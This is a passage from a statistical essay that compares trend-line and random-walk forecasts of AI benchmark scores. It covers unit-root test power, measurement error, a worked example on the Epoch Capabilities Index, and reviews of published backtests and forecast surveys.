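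The power of the Dickey–Fuller test is its chance of rejecting the random walk when the record does return to a line. Gonzalo and Lee simulated records of 100 values with unrelated shocks and included a trend in the regression. Power was 18% when φ was 0.9 and 8% when φ was 0.95, compared with the 5% that rejecting at random would give.

Dropping the trend from the regression would raise the 18% to 31%, but a rising record needs the trend. Stock shows that if the regression omits a trend the series has, the estimate of φ tends towards 1, so the test would not reject a unit root even on a very long record.

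When φ is near 1, power depends mainly on N(1 − φ), an approximation that Stock uses throughout his chapter, so we can use Gonzalo and Lee's results to estimate power for shorter records. With 50 values, power is about 18% when φ is 0.8 and 8% when it is 0.9. With 25 values, it is about 8% when φ is 0.8. With Epoch AI's 13 values and a φ of 0.5, it is roughly 10%.

Better tests have more power, but still not enough for short records. DF-GLS, which estimates the trend more efficiently before testing, raised power from 22% to 60% in Stock's simulations of 100 values with φ at 0.9 and no trend to estimate. Estimating a trend makes the problem harder for every test. For tests that do not depend on the trend's level or slope, Stock's upper limit on power reaches 50% only when N(1 − φ) is about 13.5. That requires φ to be about 0.87 or lower with 100 values, and about 0.46 or lower with 25. With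 13 values, deviations from the trend would have to vanish almost completely within one step.

Gonzalo and Lee think unit-root tests are criticized too much for low power, because ordinary t-tests can have the same problem. In records of 100 values where φ was really 0.4, a t-test of whether φ was 0.5 had 25% power, or 13% if the regression included one unnecessary lag. So 100 values are too few to reliably distinguish any two values of φ that differ by only 0.1.

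### Why a longer span helps more than denser sampling

Testing more models in the same period adds values but brings φ closer to 1. If deviations fade at a rate κ per year and the values are g years apart, then φ = e^(−κg). A record spanning T years has about T/g values, so

N(1 − φ) = (T/g)(1 − e^(−κg)) ≈ κT

when g is small. The sampling interval cancels out, leaving only the span and the speed at which deviations fade. In the table, half of each deviation disappears within a year.

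| Record | Values | φ per step | N(1 − φ) | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years, yearly | 10 | 0.50 | 5.0 | 8% |
| 10 years, monthly | 120 | 0.94 | 6.7 | 11% |
| 20 years, yearly | 20 | 0.50 | 10.0 | 18% |

Sampling a series monthly instead of yearly gives twelve times as many values, but it helps a unit-root test less than doubling the number of years. In economic data, too, φ is closer to 1 when sampling is more frequent. Diebold and Kilian report that estimates are typically above 0.97 for quarterly macroeconomic series, above 0.99 for monthly ones and higher still for daily ones.

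If a lead over the AI trend halves every six months, a unit-root test has about a 6% chance of detecting this return to trend in the 21 months covered by Epoch AI's current line. The chance rises to about 14% over the six years between GPT-2 and o3 on METR's chart. Even a test that reached Stock's upper limit on power would need almost ten years of data for a 50% chance. US output has a much longer history, and Diebold and Senhadji (1996) argue in *Deterministic vs. Stochastic Trend in U.S. GNP, Yet Again* that tests over such long spans can be informative.

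### Where benchmark data break the assumptions

The calculations so far assume clean, evenly spaced values. If deviations halve every six months, 94% of a lead remains after 16 days, the shortest gap between Epoch AI's record-setters, but only 71% remains after three months, so no single φ fits the whole series. The analyst can replace φ with e^(−κg), where κ is the decay rate and g is the gap between releases, and let the expected gain and the variance of the shocks depend on g. Fuller's tables no longer apply in that case, so the analyst has to simulate critical values using the real release dates. Filling in the missing months by interpolation is worse, because it creates smooth changes that nobody observed.

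Measurement error, which can make a random walk appear to return to a line, does more damage. If each score contains an independent error mₜ, the observed gains of a random walk with drift are

μ + eₜ + mₜ − mₜ₋₁

The errors add what statisticians call a moving-average term, which is equivalent to replacing each shock εₜ with εₜ − θεₜ₋₁. The value of θ depends on how large the noise is compared with the true steps:

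variance of the noise ÷ variance of the true steps = θ ÷ (1 − θ)²

Gonzalo and Lee simulated random walks with such terms. The table shows how often the test wrongly rejected a random walk when the series had 100 values and the regression included a trend. The rate should be 5%.

| Noise variance ÷ step variance | θ | No lags | One lag | Four lags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 36% | 10% | 5% |
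| 2 | 0.5 | 80% | 31% | 6% |
| 7.8 | 0.7 | 100% | 82% | 17% |

These levels of noise are plausible for AI benchmarks. On Epoch AI's index, the standard error of the record score is about as large as the average gain, although models may share part of that error, and shared error doesn't cause this problem. With 100 values, adding lags mostly solves the problem, but 13 values are too few to support four lags. The standard rules for choosing lags don't help much either, because they tend to select too few when θ is close to 1, as Ng and Perron note.

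Schwert (2002), in *Tests for Unit Roots*, a reprint of a 1989 study, found that the Phillips–Perron tests were more sensitive to such misspecification than regressions with many lags. These tests adjust the statistic for autocorrelation instead of adding lags. In Stock's simulations, one Phillips–Perron test wrongly rejected 65% of random walks when θ was 0.5. A forecaster who trusted such a rejection would adopt the fixed line and its narrow error band.

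Because a frontier record cannot fall, its steps are lopsided, which makes the tabulated critical values less accurate for short records. This does not itself violate the null hypothesis, since a random walk whose steps are all positive is still a random walk. Selecting only the best scores matters more. After an exceptional or lucky result, another model usually takes longer to beat the record. Over calendar time, the record therefore jumps and then stays flat, much as it would if it were returning to a trend line. The random walks simulated to produce the critical values need the same selection.

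Ceilings similarly make a permanent shock look like one that fades. If a model's underlying ability improves for good, its lead in percentage points still shrinks as every model approaches 100%. Converting a score p to log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), removes the ceiling but magnifies the noise near it. On a test of 100 questions, one lucky answer that raises a score from 98% to 99% adds as much to the log-odds as the 17 extra correct answers that raise it from 50% to 67%.

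### A field that changed its mind

In 1982, the economists Charles Nelson and Charles Plosser applied Dickey–Fuller tests to 14 long annual series for the United States, some covering a century. They could not reject a unit root in 13 of them. This suggested that shocks to output might be permanent, whereas many economists had thought of recessions as temporary dips below a smooth trend. Stock writes that, in a leading interpretation, the result supported theories that explain business cycles by real causes, such as changes in technology.

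The evidence was weaker than it looked because a test with low power is likely to fail to reject a unit root whether or not the series has one. Kwiatkowski and colleagues reversed the test, making a fixed trend the null hypothesis, and could not reject it for many of the same series. Perron had also shown that a series with a single break in a fixed trend can look like it has a unit root.

Cochrane (1991), in *A critique of the application of unit root tests*, raised the more basic objection that any series with a unit root is the sum of a random walk and a part whose deviations fade, and the random walk can be arbitrarily small. If a record varies around a line by about 2 points, adding a random walk with typical steps of 0.1 points gives it a unit root. Over 13 steps the added walk typically moves less than 0.4 points, so no test could detect it, though over thousands of steps it would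 dominate. It is just as hard to recognize a record that has no unit root, because one with φ at 0.99 behaves almost like a random walk over any short period.

Tests can therefore separate the two classes only if the analyst rules out the cases in between. It is legitimate to test a pure random walk against a line with quickly fading deviations, but the restriction to those two cases is the analyst's assumption rather than a result from the data. Cochrane adds that even a correct classification may be unhelpful, because in a short sample the theory for fixed trends better describes a series with a tiny random-walk part.

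In a 1990 paper, Christiano and Eichenbaum doubted both that economists know whether US output has a unit root and that they should care. Cochrane cites their paper for counterexamples to the claim that the question matters economically. Diebold and Senhadji replied that "we don't know, and we don't care" had become an uncritical slogan, because models with and without a unit root give different long-run forecasts.

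### Whether testing improves forecasts

Diebold and Kilian tested this by simulation. Each artificial series was a line plus deviations, with φ set at 0.5, 0.9, 0.97, 0.99 or 1 and the other parameters taken from US output. They compared three strategies:

- always use the drift forecast
- always estimate a line and φ together, and forecast a gradual return to the line
- run a Dickey–Fuller test at the 5% level, and use the line only if it rejects the random walk

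They ran 20,000 trials for each case, with 25 to 1,000 values and forecasts 1 to 100 steps ahead, and scored each strategy by its average squared error.

Testing for a unit root first was at least about as accurate as always using the drift forecast in almost every case. Whether it was more accurate than always using the line depended on φ and the length of the record. In a version based on annual data, testing first was better at every record length and forecast distance when φ was 0.97 or higher. When φ was 0.9, testing first was better for records of up to about 70 years, and the line was better for longer ones. When φ was 0.5, the two were about equal.

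Low power did little harm because the test mostly failed to reject a false unit root in cases where assuming one adds little forecast error. If φ is 0.97 and the record is short, the drift forecast wrongly assumes a unit root but is often more accurate than the true model with an estimated φ. The estimate is usually too low, which pulls the forecast back to the trend line too fast, and occasionally it exceeds 1 and the forecast explodes. In long records these estimation problems disappear, and wrongly choosing the drift forecast adds substantial error. With φ at 0.9, its squared error at long range approaches twice that of the trend line.

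This result does not contradict Cochrane's argument, because Diebold and Kilian do not claim that the test finds the true model. The result is a good reason to start with the drift forecast for short records, since a test with so little power will nearly always select it. It is a weaker guide to AI benchmarks, because the shortest simulated records had almost twice as many values as Epoch AI's line, and the simulations had no measurement error, uneven gaps or changes of slope. Diebold and Kilian also scored only central forecasts, so their simulations do not show whether the chosen model's error band is wide enough.

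### Using the result as a weight

A better use of the test is to adjust the odds on the two models:

odds on the line after the test = odds before × (chance of the result if the line is true ÷ chance of the result if the random walk is true)

Suppose the forecaster considers a trend line and a random walk equally likely, and the test has a power of 10% and a false-rejection rate of 5%. If the test fails to reject the random walk, the likelihood ratio is 0.90 ÷ 0.95, and the line's probability falls from 50% to 49%. If the test rejects it, the ratio is 2 and the probability rises to 67%. The forecaster should estimate the power and the false-rejection rate by simulation, using the record's own dates, noise and selection of best scores. If noise raises the false-rejection rate to the level of the power, a rejection leaves the probability unchanged.

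The imaginary index stood at 114 in month 10, 4 points above its trend. For month 20, the fixed line gives a forecast of 120 with a typical error of about 2.3 points, and the random walk gives 124 with a typical error of about 6.3. At even odds, the combined forecast is 122 with a typical error of 5.2. If the test rejects the random walk, the combined forecast becomes 121.3 with an error of 4.5, still about twice the fixed line's error. The forecaster should publish the two separate forecasts and their weights along with the combined one, so that readers who start from different odds can recombine them.

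## A worked comparison on the Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI publishes the scores behind its trend line, so anyone can compare a fitted line with a random walk on the same data. The table lists the 13 record-setting reasoning models as of 1 September 2026. The fits, tests and forecasts in this section are new calculations from these scores, not Epoch AI's results, though the fitted line matches the published one.

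| Model | Release date | Days since first | ECI | Distance from fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 12 Sept 2024 | 0 | 136.64 | −0.7 |
| o1 | 17 Dec 2024 | 96 | 142.67 | +1.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 Mar 2025 | 200 | 144.63 | −0.4 |
| o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | 216 | 147.06 | +1.4 |
| o3-pro | 10 June 2025 | 271 | 147.51 | −0.3 |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 329 | 150.00 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 Oct 2025 | 390 | 150.29 | −2.2 |
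| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 Nov 2025 | 432 | 153.06 | −1.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 Dec 2025 | 455 | 155.07 | +0.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 Feb 2026 | 511 | 156.22 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 Mar 2026 | 539 | 158.55 | +0.3 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 Apr 2026 | 588 | 161.71 | +1.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 635 | 162.48 | +0.5 |

### How well the line fits

The least-squares line rises 14.2 points a year and has an R² of 0.98. This is higher than the figure nearer 0.9 that the width of Epoch AI's 90% band suggested, because the band also includes uncertainty in the scores. A random walk with the same average pace and equally irregular gains would typically have an R² of about 0.96, so 0.98 is hardly evidence for a fixed line.

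The distances from the line are more informative. Their Durbin–Watson statistic is 1.9, compared with an average of a little over 1 for a random walk of this length. The correlation between neighbouring distances is 0.03, so a lead over the line usually disappears by the next record. The gains show the same pattern. For example, o1 gained 6 points in 96 days, and the next record added 2 points in 104 days. After adjusting for the uneven time between records, the correlation between neighbouring gains is about −0.5. A random walk would give a value near zero, although with 12 gains the estimate could easily be off by 0.3.

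This is the best evidence for the line in the dataset, but it fails the formal test. A Dickey–Fuller regression on the distances from the line gives a statistic of about −3.2, and rejecting a random walk would require about −3.9 or lower. With so few values, failing to reject a random walk isn't much evidence for one.

Errors in the scores could also explain the pattern. Independent errors of about 1 point in each model's score would be enough to account for all the irregularity in the gains. Epoch AI's confidence intervals imply a typical error of 1.4 points. Scores typically fall only 1.2 points from the line, which suggests that neighbouring models share part of their error. Shared errors add little scatter because they move several scores together. The noise therefore makes it impossible to tell from these 13 scores whether the models' true abilities follow a line closely or wander a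 little.

A driftless random walk is easier to rule out, but the usual calculation overstates the case against it. After twelve steps with a typical size of 2.6 points, such a walk would typically end about 9 points above or below its start. The record rose 25.8 points, which is 2.9 times as far. But gains that are all positive always give a large ratio, and twelve equal gains would give √12, or about 3.5, whatever their size. The result therefore mostly reflects the selection of record-setters, which makes every gain positive.

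### The forecasts for June 2027

The random walk with drift uses the average pace of 25.84 points in 635 days. After adjusting for the uneven gaps between records, the gains' departures from that pace suggest that a year's shocks would typically add up to 4.6 points. The table compares the two forecasts for 9 June 2027, one year after the last record in the data.

| | Fitted line | Random walk with drift |
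|---|---|---|
| Pace, points a year | 14.2 | 14.9 |
| Standard error of the pace | 0.6 | 3.5 |
| Forecast for 9 June 2027 | 176.1 | 177.3 |
| Standard error of the forecast | 1.6 | 5.8 |
| 95% interval | 172.5 to 179.7 | 164.6 to 190.0 |

The central forecasts differ by little more than a point, or about a month of progress at either pace, but the intervals differ far more. Epoch AI notes that when it launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, the time horizon at the top of the line's interval is less than 3 times the one at the bottom, compared with more than 30 times for the random walk.

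The random walk's interval is probably too wide, because the calculation treats every error in the scores as a permanent change in ability. If each score had an independent error of 0.7 points, the standard error of the random walk's forecast would fall from 5.8 points to a little over 4. The line's interval is probably too narrow, because its calculation assumes the line is correct.

### Forecasts of records that were held out

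For a fairer comparison, the table shows forecasts from three dates, each using only the records set by that date. For the first two dates, it also shows how the forecasts change when the history starts with a different model.

| Forecast made | Target date | First record used | No change | Drift forecast | Fitted line | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 June 2024 | 7 Aug 2025 | GPT-4 | 130.0 | 133.4 | 131.3 | 150.0 |
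| 20 June 2024 | 7 Aug 2025 | Claude 3 Opus | 130.0 | 142.9 | 143.0 | 150.0 |
| 7 Aug 2025 | 9 June 2026 | GPT-4 | 150.0 | 158.3 | 158.5 | 162.5 |
| 7 Aug 2025 | 9 June 2026 | o1-mini | 150.0 | 162.4 | 162.0 | 162.5 |
| 7 Aug 2025 | 9 June 2026 | o1 | 150.0 | 159.6 | 159.3 | 162.5 |
| 9 June 2026 | 9 Nov 2026 | o1-mini | 162.5 | 168.7 | 167.9 | 174 |

In every row, both trend forecasts beat the no-change forecast. The fitted line never beats the drift forecast by more than 0.2 points, and in the first row it is 2 points worse.

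#### From August 2025

The trend forecasts did best when they were based on the six reasoning records up to GPT-5. The line missed Claude Fable 5's score ten months later by 0.4 points, and the drift forecast missed it by less than 0.1. That score has a margin of error of about 3 points either way, so the difference between the two misses is too small to show which forecast was more accurate.

By luck, both forecasts also missed by less than their formulas predicted. With only six records, the line's formula gave a typical error of 2.2 points, and the random walk's gave 7.2. A method that scores the whole distribution would favour the line, because its forecast was more confident and still right. It gave the actual result about three times the probability density that the random walk did. That advantage is modest and comes from a single outcome.

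The accuracy also depends on starting with o1-mini. Epoch AI had a good reason to start there, since o1-mini was one of the first two reasoning models, but that choice is much easier to defend after another year of steady progress. In August 2025, a forecaster might have dropped o1-mini because its score was lower and less certain than the later ones. The line and drift forecasts would then both have been about 3 points too low, and using every record since GPT-4 would have made them about 4 points too low. The two methods agree to within half a point in each case, so the starting date mattered far more than the method.

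#### From June 2024

The earlier test uses the five records that began with GPT-4:

| Model | Release date | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 Mar 2023 | 126.19 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29 Feb 2024 | 126.51 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 9 Apr 2024 | 127.61 |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 128.80 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 130.00 |

The drift over those 15 months was 3 points a year. Over the next 13½ months the record rose at almost 18 points a year. All three forecasts were too low, the no-change forecast by 20 points, the line by 18.7 and the drift forecast by 16.6.

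The random walk gave a better estimate of its own uncertainty. Its 95% interval reached 147.8, about 2 points short of the actual score, while the line's stopped at 138.5. Neither interval was wide enough, because both methods assume the underlying pace stays constant.

Much of the failure comes from the 352 days between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, when the record rose by only 0.3 points. Without GPT-4 in the data, both methods forecast about 143, which is far better but still 7 points too low. Nobody could have known in June 2024 to ignore this pause, and a forecaster who always ignores slow periods would do badly when progress really slows.

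#### From June 2026

The third forecast has the advantage that its target came after Epoch AI published the table and the line. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, set a record of 174. The previous high was 169, from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

The line forecast 167.9 for that date, about 6 points too low, and the drift forecast was about 5 points too low. The line's textbook 95% interval ended at 171.0, well below the new record, while the random walk's ended at 176.0. Scoring the whole forecast distribution now favours the random walk by between 20 and 50 to one, if the index score is accurate to within a point. That outweighs the line's advantage from the previous test.

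Epoch AI's own 90% band is wider and fits the new record much better. Its upper end on 9 November was about 173.9, almost exactly the record score. With that band, the line gave the result roughly the same probability density as the random walk did. The November score is therefore strong evidence against the textbook interval but only weak evidence against the line.

If the old trend line still holds, the record should reach about 176 in June 2027, only 2 points above its November 2026 level. The random-walk forecast starts from that November level of 174 and reaches about 183 by the same date. If the underlying pace has increased, even 183 would be too low. Bogaart and colleagues mention that AI's contributions to AI research could be speeding up progress, but stress that Claude Fable 5.2 is a single data point.

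### How the index affects the comparison

A forecaster in August 2025 could not have used the scores in these tables. Epoch AI fits all models and benchmarks together, so a model's score can shift when results are added for other models. These shifts can also change which models count as record-setters. In Epoch AI's table of models up to December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro led with 154.0 and GPT-5.2 scored 152.0. By September 2026, GPT-5.2 was slightly ahead, with 153.3 to Gemini 3 Pro's 153.1.

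The forecasts can also be tested on the older table, whose scores are closer to what a forecaster would have seen at the time. It has eight reasoning records, from o1-mini to Gemini 3 Pro. For 9 June 2026, the line gives 161.1, the drift forecast gives 162.2, and the no-change forecast gives 154.0. The actual figure in the later table is 162.5. Revised scores therefore don't explain why the trend forecasts did well over that period, although this check covers only its last seven months.

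Revisions matter more for the November result. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 166, which had risen to 169 by the time Claude Fable 5.2 came out. That three-point revision is larger than the average gain from one record to the next. If Claude Fable 5.2's score later fell by three points, it would be at the top of the line's textbook interval instead of well outside it.

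Epoch AI also changed its scoring method between the September table and the November score. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says the new method gives better-justified uncertainty estimates. According to Bogaart and colleagues, the change moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about 1 point on average. Scores at the top of the scale, where models get many benchmarks almost entirely right, could have moved by more than that.

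Epoch AI's *Methodology* says the new method can't use scores of exactly 0% or 100%, so it replaces them with 0.1% and 99.9%. The cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, and a different one could noticeably change how much more a perfect score counts than a nearly perfect one, because 99.9% is 6.9 on the log-odds scale and 99% is 4.6. *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) raised this problem eight days after Claude Fable 5.2's release.

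Benchmarks measure high abilities less precisely, even before models reach perfect scores. *a benchmark is a sensor* illustrates this with a simple model of one benchmark, the hardest tier of Epoch AI's FrontierMath problems. A score of 50% would put a model at 161.6 on the index, give or take 0.75, while a score of 95% would put it at 176, give or take 4. The fitted line also puts the record at 176 in June 2027, but with a standard error of only 1.6. The index should have a smaller error than any single benchmark because it combines many and adds harder ones, but a forecast interval that ignores the loss of precision at high abilities is still too narrow.

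Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, so neither score has a stated error. These models are also the starting point and the target of the June 2024 forecast, so the 20-point rise in that test is set by definition. The data determine only the size of the earlier gains relative to that rise. From GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the record rose 3.8 points, about a fifth of the later rise. The forecasts failed because the earlier gains were so much smaller, and a different choice of units would not change that.

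Uneven spacing on the index's scale could change the comparison. Epoch AI describes the index as linear, so that in theory a 10-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that modelling assumptions determine the spacing, as they do for IQ. If the upper part of the scale were stretched, steady progress would look like acceleration, and both the line and the drift forecast would come out too low.

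OpenAI made 10 of the 13 models, so errors peculiar to that company could also affect much of the record. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can optimise their models for particular benchmarks and may report their most flattering results. It runs some tests itself and uses independent leaderboards to limit selective reporting. If such practices gave OpenAI's models a constant advantage, the slope would hardly change, but an advantage that grew from one model to the next would make the line too steep while leaving it just as straight.

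### Records and ordinary dates

Every target date in the table of held-out forecasts is a day when a model set a new record. This favours the trend forecasts, because the record is highest relative to the fitted line on those days and then stays flat while the line keeps rising. Over the 21 months from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5, the record averaged 1.1 points below the line, or about four weeks behind it.

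The no-change forecast can be the most accurate on a date between records. By 1 September 2026, no model in Epoch AI's data had beaten Claude Fable 5, so a no-change forecast made on 9 June was exactly right. The trend line was 2.7 points too high and the drift forecast was 3.4 points too high. Ten weeks later, after the release of Claude Fable 5.2, the no-change forecast was 11.5 points too low. A forecast of the best available model's score on a given day should allow for the wait between records, which neither trend forecast does.

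## How published backtests and dated forecasts have fared

Published tests of benchmark forecasts usually report how far the forecasts missed, but rarely how far a simple baseline would have missed. A 6-point miss is impressive if the score rose by 40 points in the meantime, but poor if the score rose by only 3. Economists learned to insist on such a baseline after a study of exchange rates.

### The random walk that economists could not beat

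By the late 1970s, economists had several models that explained exchange rates by differences between countries in money supply, income, interest rates and inflation. The models fitted past data reasonably well. *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies* (Meese and Rogoff, 1983) tested whether they could also predict. Meese and Rogoff first estimated the models on monthly data from March 1973 to November 1976 and forecast exchange rates 1, 3, 6 and 12 months ahead. They then added a month of data, re-estimated every model and forecast again, repeating this until they reached June 1981.

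The models even had the actual future values of money supply, income and the other inputs, which no real forecaster would have had. The main versions still did not have a lower typical error than the no-change forecast for any of the four dollar exchange rates. A few variants did slightly better for one rate at one forecast horizon. Adding drift to the random walk slightly improved its forecasts for the pound but made them much worse for the yen.

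The no-change forecast was also inaccurate, with a typical error of 18% for the yen at twelve months. Meese and Rogoff suggest that it won partly because it had no coefficients to estimate, and a restriction that is roughly right often beats a coefficient estimated from little data. In Diebold and Kilian's simulations, the drift forecast did better on short records for the same reason.

Exchange rates can fall as easily as rise, so a forecast of no change is much harder to beat for a currency than for the best benchmark score to date, which can't fall. Benchmark forecasts can still be tested the way the exchange-rate forecasts were, with coefficients estimated only from earlier data and every model compared with the same baseline.

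### Measuring and testing an advantage

A common way to report such comparisons is Theil's U, named after the econometrician Henri Theil. In essence, it is

U = typical error of the forecast ÷ typical error of the no-change forecast

U is a forecast's typical error divided by the typical error of predicting no change. A U of 1 means the forecast is no better than predicting no change, and skill is 1 − U. One of Meese and Rogoff's models had a typical error of 21.8% in its twelve-month forecasts of the yen, against 18.3% for predicting no change, which gives a U of 1.19 and a skill of −19%.

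A second statistic with the same name runs from 0 to 1 and has no such baseline. The Economics Network's *Forecast Evaluation using Theil's Inequality Coefficients* gives an example in which the two statistics rank a pair of forecasts differently. The series alternates between 1 and −1, one forecast is nearly always zero, and the other misses by 2 every time. The statistic with the baseline correctly ranks the first forecast as better, at 0.50 against 1.00, while the other ranks it as worse, at 0.96 against 0.50.

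U does not show whether a difference could be luck. The usual test for that is the Diebold–Mariano test, which Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, set out as follows. For each date, take the difference between the two forecasts' losses, usually their squared errors:

dₜ = loss(e₁ₜ) − loss(e₂ₜ)

The test statistic is then

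DM = √T × d̄ ÷ ω̂

where T is the number of forecasts, d̄ is the average difference, and ω̂ measures how much the differences vary, allowing for correlation between them. That allowance matters because long-range forecasts overlap. If someone forecasts six months ahead every month, neighbouring forecasts share five months of surprises, so their errors tend to be similar. The standard estimate for forecasts h steps ahead is

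ω̂² = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + … + γₕ₋₁)

where γⱼ is the covariance between differences j dates apart.

With few forecasts, these covariances are so noisy that their sum can be negative, and then ω̂ does not exist. In Harvey and colleagues' simulations of forecasts six steps ahead, this happened about 20% of the time with 16 forecasts and over 40% with 8. Diebold and Mariano had suggested treating a negative estimate as zero, but that makes the statistic infinite, so a two-sided test would always conclude that one forecast is better. Harvey and colleagues instead recommend an estimator that cannot be negative. The usual correction for small samples also shrinks the statistic, by about 70% with 8 forecasts six steps ahead.

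Meese and Rogoff also had few separate outcomes to test against, since their twelve-month forecasts covered fewer than five separate years. They didn't need a formal test because the random walk nearly always had the smallest error, so no other model could be significantly better. Their follow-up, *Was It Real?* (1985), introduced a test that is valid when long-range forecasts overlap. Most tests of AI forecasts have fewer than eight separate outcomes, whether or not the forecasts overlap.

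### Backtests on benchmark scores

David Owen's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (Epoch AI, 2023) is an early backtest that used training compute to predict scores on BIG-Bench and MMLU, two large collections of test questions. It covered 36 model sizes from 11 architectures, across five orders of magnitude of compute. Owen fitted an S-curve to the smaller models' scores and used it to predict the larger models' scores. Across a tenfold increase in compute, predictions for the combined benchmarks were off by an average of 6 percentage points.

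Single tasks were harder to predict. The error was below 10% for over half of them, but a minority had large errors, and the average error was 18 points in the 2024 version of the study. The predictions beat each task's average score, but that is a weak baseline when larger models score higher, because the average includes all the small models. The natural no-change forecast would be the score of the largest model in the fit. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much skill the 6 points represent.

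Owen's test also involved extrapolating over compute rather than time. Like Meese and Rogoff's models, the S-curve used the true value of its input, here the compute of the AI models whose scores it had to predict. A forecaster in 2023 would also have had to predict how much compute developers would use and how much their algorithms would improve.

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) backtested their methods on six benchmarks. They sorted 38 models into four groups by release date, then predicted each group after the first by fitting their methods to all earlier groups.

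Two of the six methods use an S-curve to predict the score directly from compute or release date. The other four use a straight line to predict a general measure of ability, then an S-curve to convert that measure into a score. The measure is either a model's Elo rating, which comes from users' votes between pairs of answers, or PC-1, the single number that best summarises a model's results across benchmarks. The table gives the typical error in percentage points for record-setting models.

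| Intermediate measure | Predicting from compute | Predicting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The comparison includes neither a no-change nor a drift forecast. A method with an error of 8.2 points beats a no-change forecast only if the record typically rose by more than that between the fit and the test. It may not have done so in every case, since some test windows lasted only two months. The ranking of the six methods is also uncertain, because few models set records and Pimpale and colleagues warn that the errors are noisy. The best of six methods on a small test will also usually look better than it is.

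*The Customer Is the Builder* reports a more recent check using METR's time horizons. It fits a trend to leading models released before coding agents arrived in February 2025 and compares the trend with eight later models. All eight had longer horizons than the trend predicted, by a median factor of 3.6. That is about 13 months of progress at one doubling every seven months.

If the eight misses were independent, the chance of all of them being too low would be 1 in 256. But if horizons follow a random walk, the misses are not independent, because one large gain early in 2025 would lift every later model above the old line. The count is therefore weak evidence, and the size of the miss is more informative. The study also has no baseline, though a no-change forecast would very probably have done worse on most of the eight.

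### Forecasts for the end of 2025

In a backtest, the researcher knows the outcomes when choosing the method, but forecasts published in advance avoid this problem. In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues forecast benchmark scores for January 2026 by predicting Elo from release date and then scores from Elo. Their "low elicitation" forecasts were for models in their own simple software setup, and their "high elicitation" forecasts were for models in the best publicly reported setups. For SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, they forecast 54% with low elicitation and 87% with high elicitation. For Cybench, which uses tasks from professional hacking competitions, they forecast 55% and 66%.

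At about the same time, the AI Digest, an online publication, collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people, many of them early in their AI careers. Epoch AI later reviewed the results. The survey covered the same two benchmarks and three others: RE-Bench (open-ended machine learning research, where 1 is a human expert's score), OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) and FrontierMath (very hard mathematics). The table uses the high-elicitation forecasts where they exist. The last column shows the survey median's skill relative to a forecast of no change from the starting score.

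| Benchmark | Starting score | Pimpale and colleagues | Survey median | Outcome | Survey's skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 0.73 (low elicitation) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% | 23% |
| Cybench | 35% | 66% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | none | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | none | 40% | 40.7% | 96% |

The outcomes are the best reported scores, so they fairly test only the high-elicitation forecasts. Scoring the 54% and 55% forecasts would require running late-2025 models in the original simple setup. The choice of setup makes a large difference. In early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified in the simple setup and 62.2% in the best public one.

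Every survey median beat the no-change forecast, but the margin depends heavily on the starting score. The 71.7% starting score for SWE-bench Verified is from o3, which OpenAI announced while the survey was open. Some respondents reasoned from the previous record of 55%. With 55% as the starting score, the no-change forecast misses by 25.9 points instead of 9.2, and the survey's skill rises from 23% to 73%. Similarly, Pimpale and colleagues' forecast of 87% has a skill of 34% measured from o3's score, or 67% measured from 62.2%.

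A drift forecast based on the latest gains would have been useless. A sensible one needs a longer record and a scale without a ceiling. Within a month of FrontierMath's release, o3 raised the record from 2% to about 24%, and at that pace the score would have passed 100% within four months. On SWE-bench Verified, two more gains as large as o3's would also have pushed the score past 100%. Epoch AI's reviewer had expected the FrontierMath score to clearly exceed 50%, and still thought a forecast of 75% would not have been unreasonable, partly because of simulations based on the little data available.

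The Elo-based forecasts are closer to that, because they extend a straight line in ratings before converting them to percentages. They missed by 6 points on SWE-bench Verified and 16 on Cybench. The survey missed in the same direction and by similar amounts, 7 and 20 points.

Epoch AI suggests that respondents' Cybench forecasts missed because they failed to extrapolate existing trends and because they expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test. The second reason may be right, but there is reason to doubt the first, since a forecast that did extrapolate the trend was almost as far off.

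On SWE-bench Verified, both forecasts were too high, perhaps because they allowed too little for the difficulty of the last problems. In Epoch AI's runs, the models had collectively solved 87% of the problems. A single model would have had to solve practically all of those problems to score 87% or 88%.

The median FrontierMath forecast was nearly perfect, but probably partly by luck. The median forecast before o3 was about 30% below the eventual score and the median after it was about 10% above, so the overall median seems to combine two groups that erred in opposite directions. The RE-Bench outcome is also less certain than it looks, because it comes from one model on five of the seven problems.

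#### The stated uncertainty

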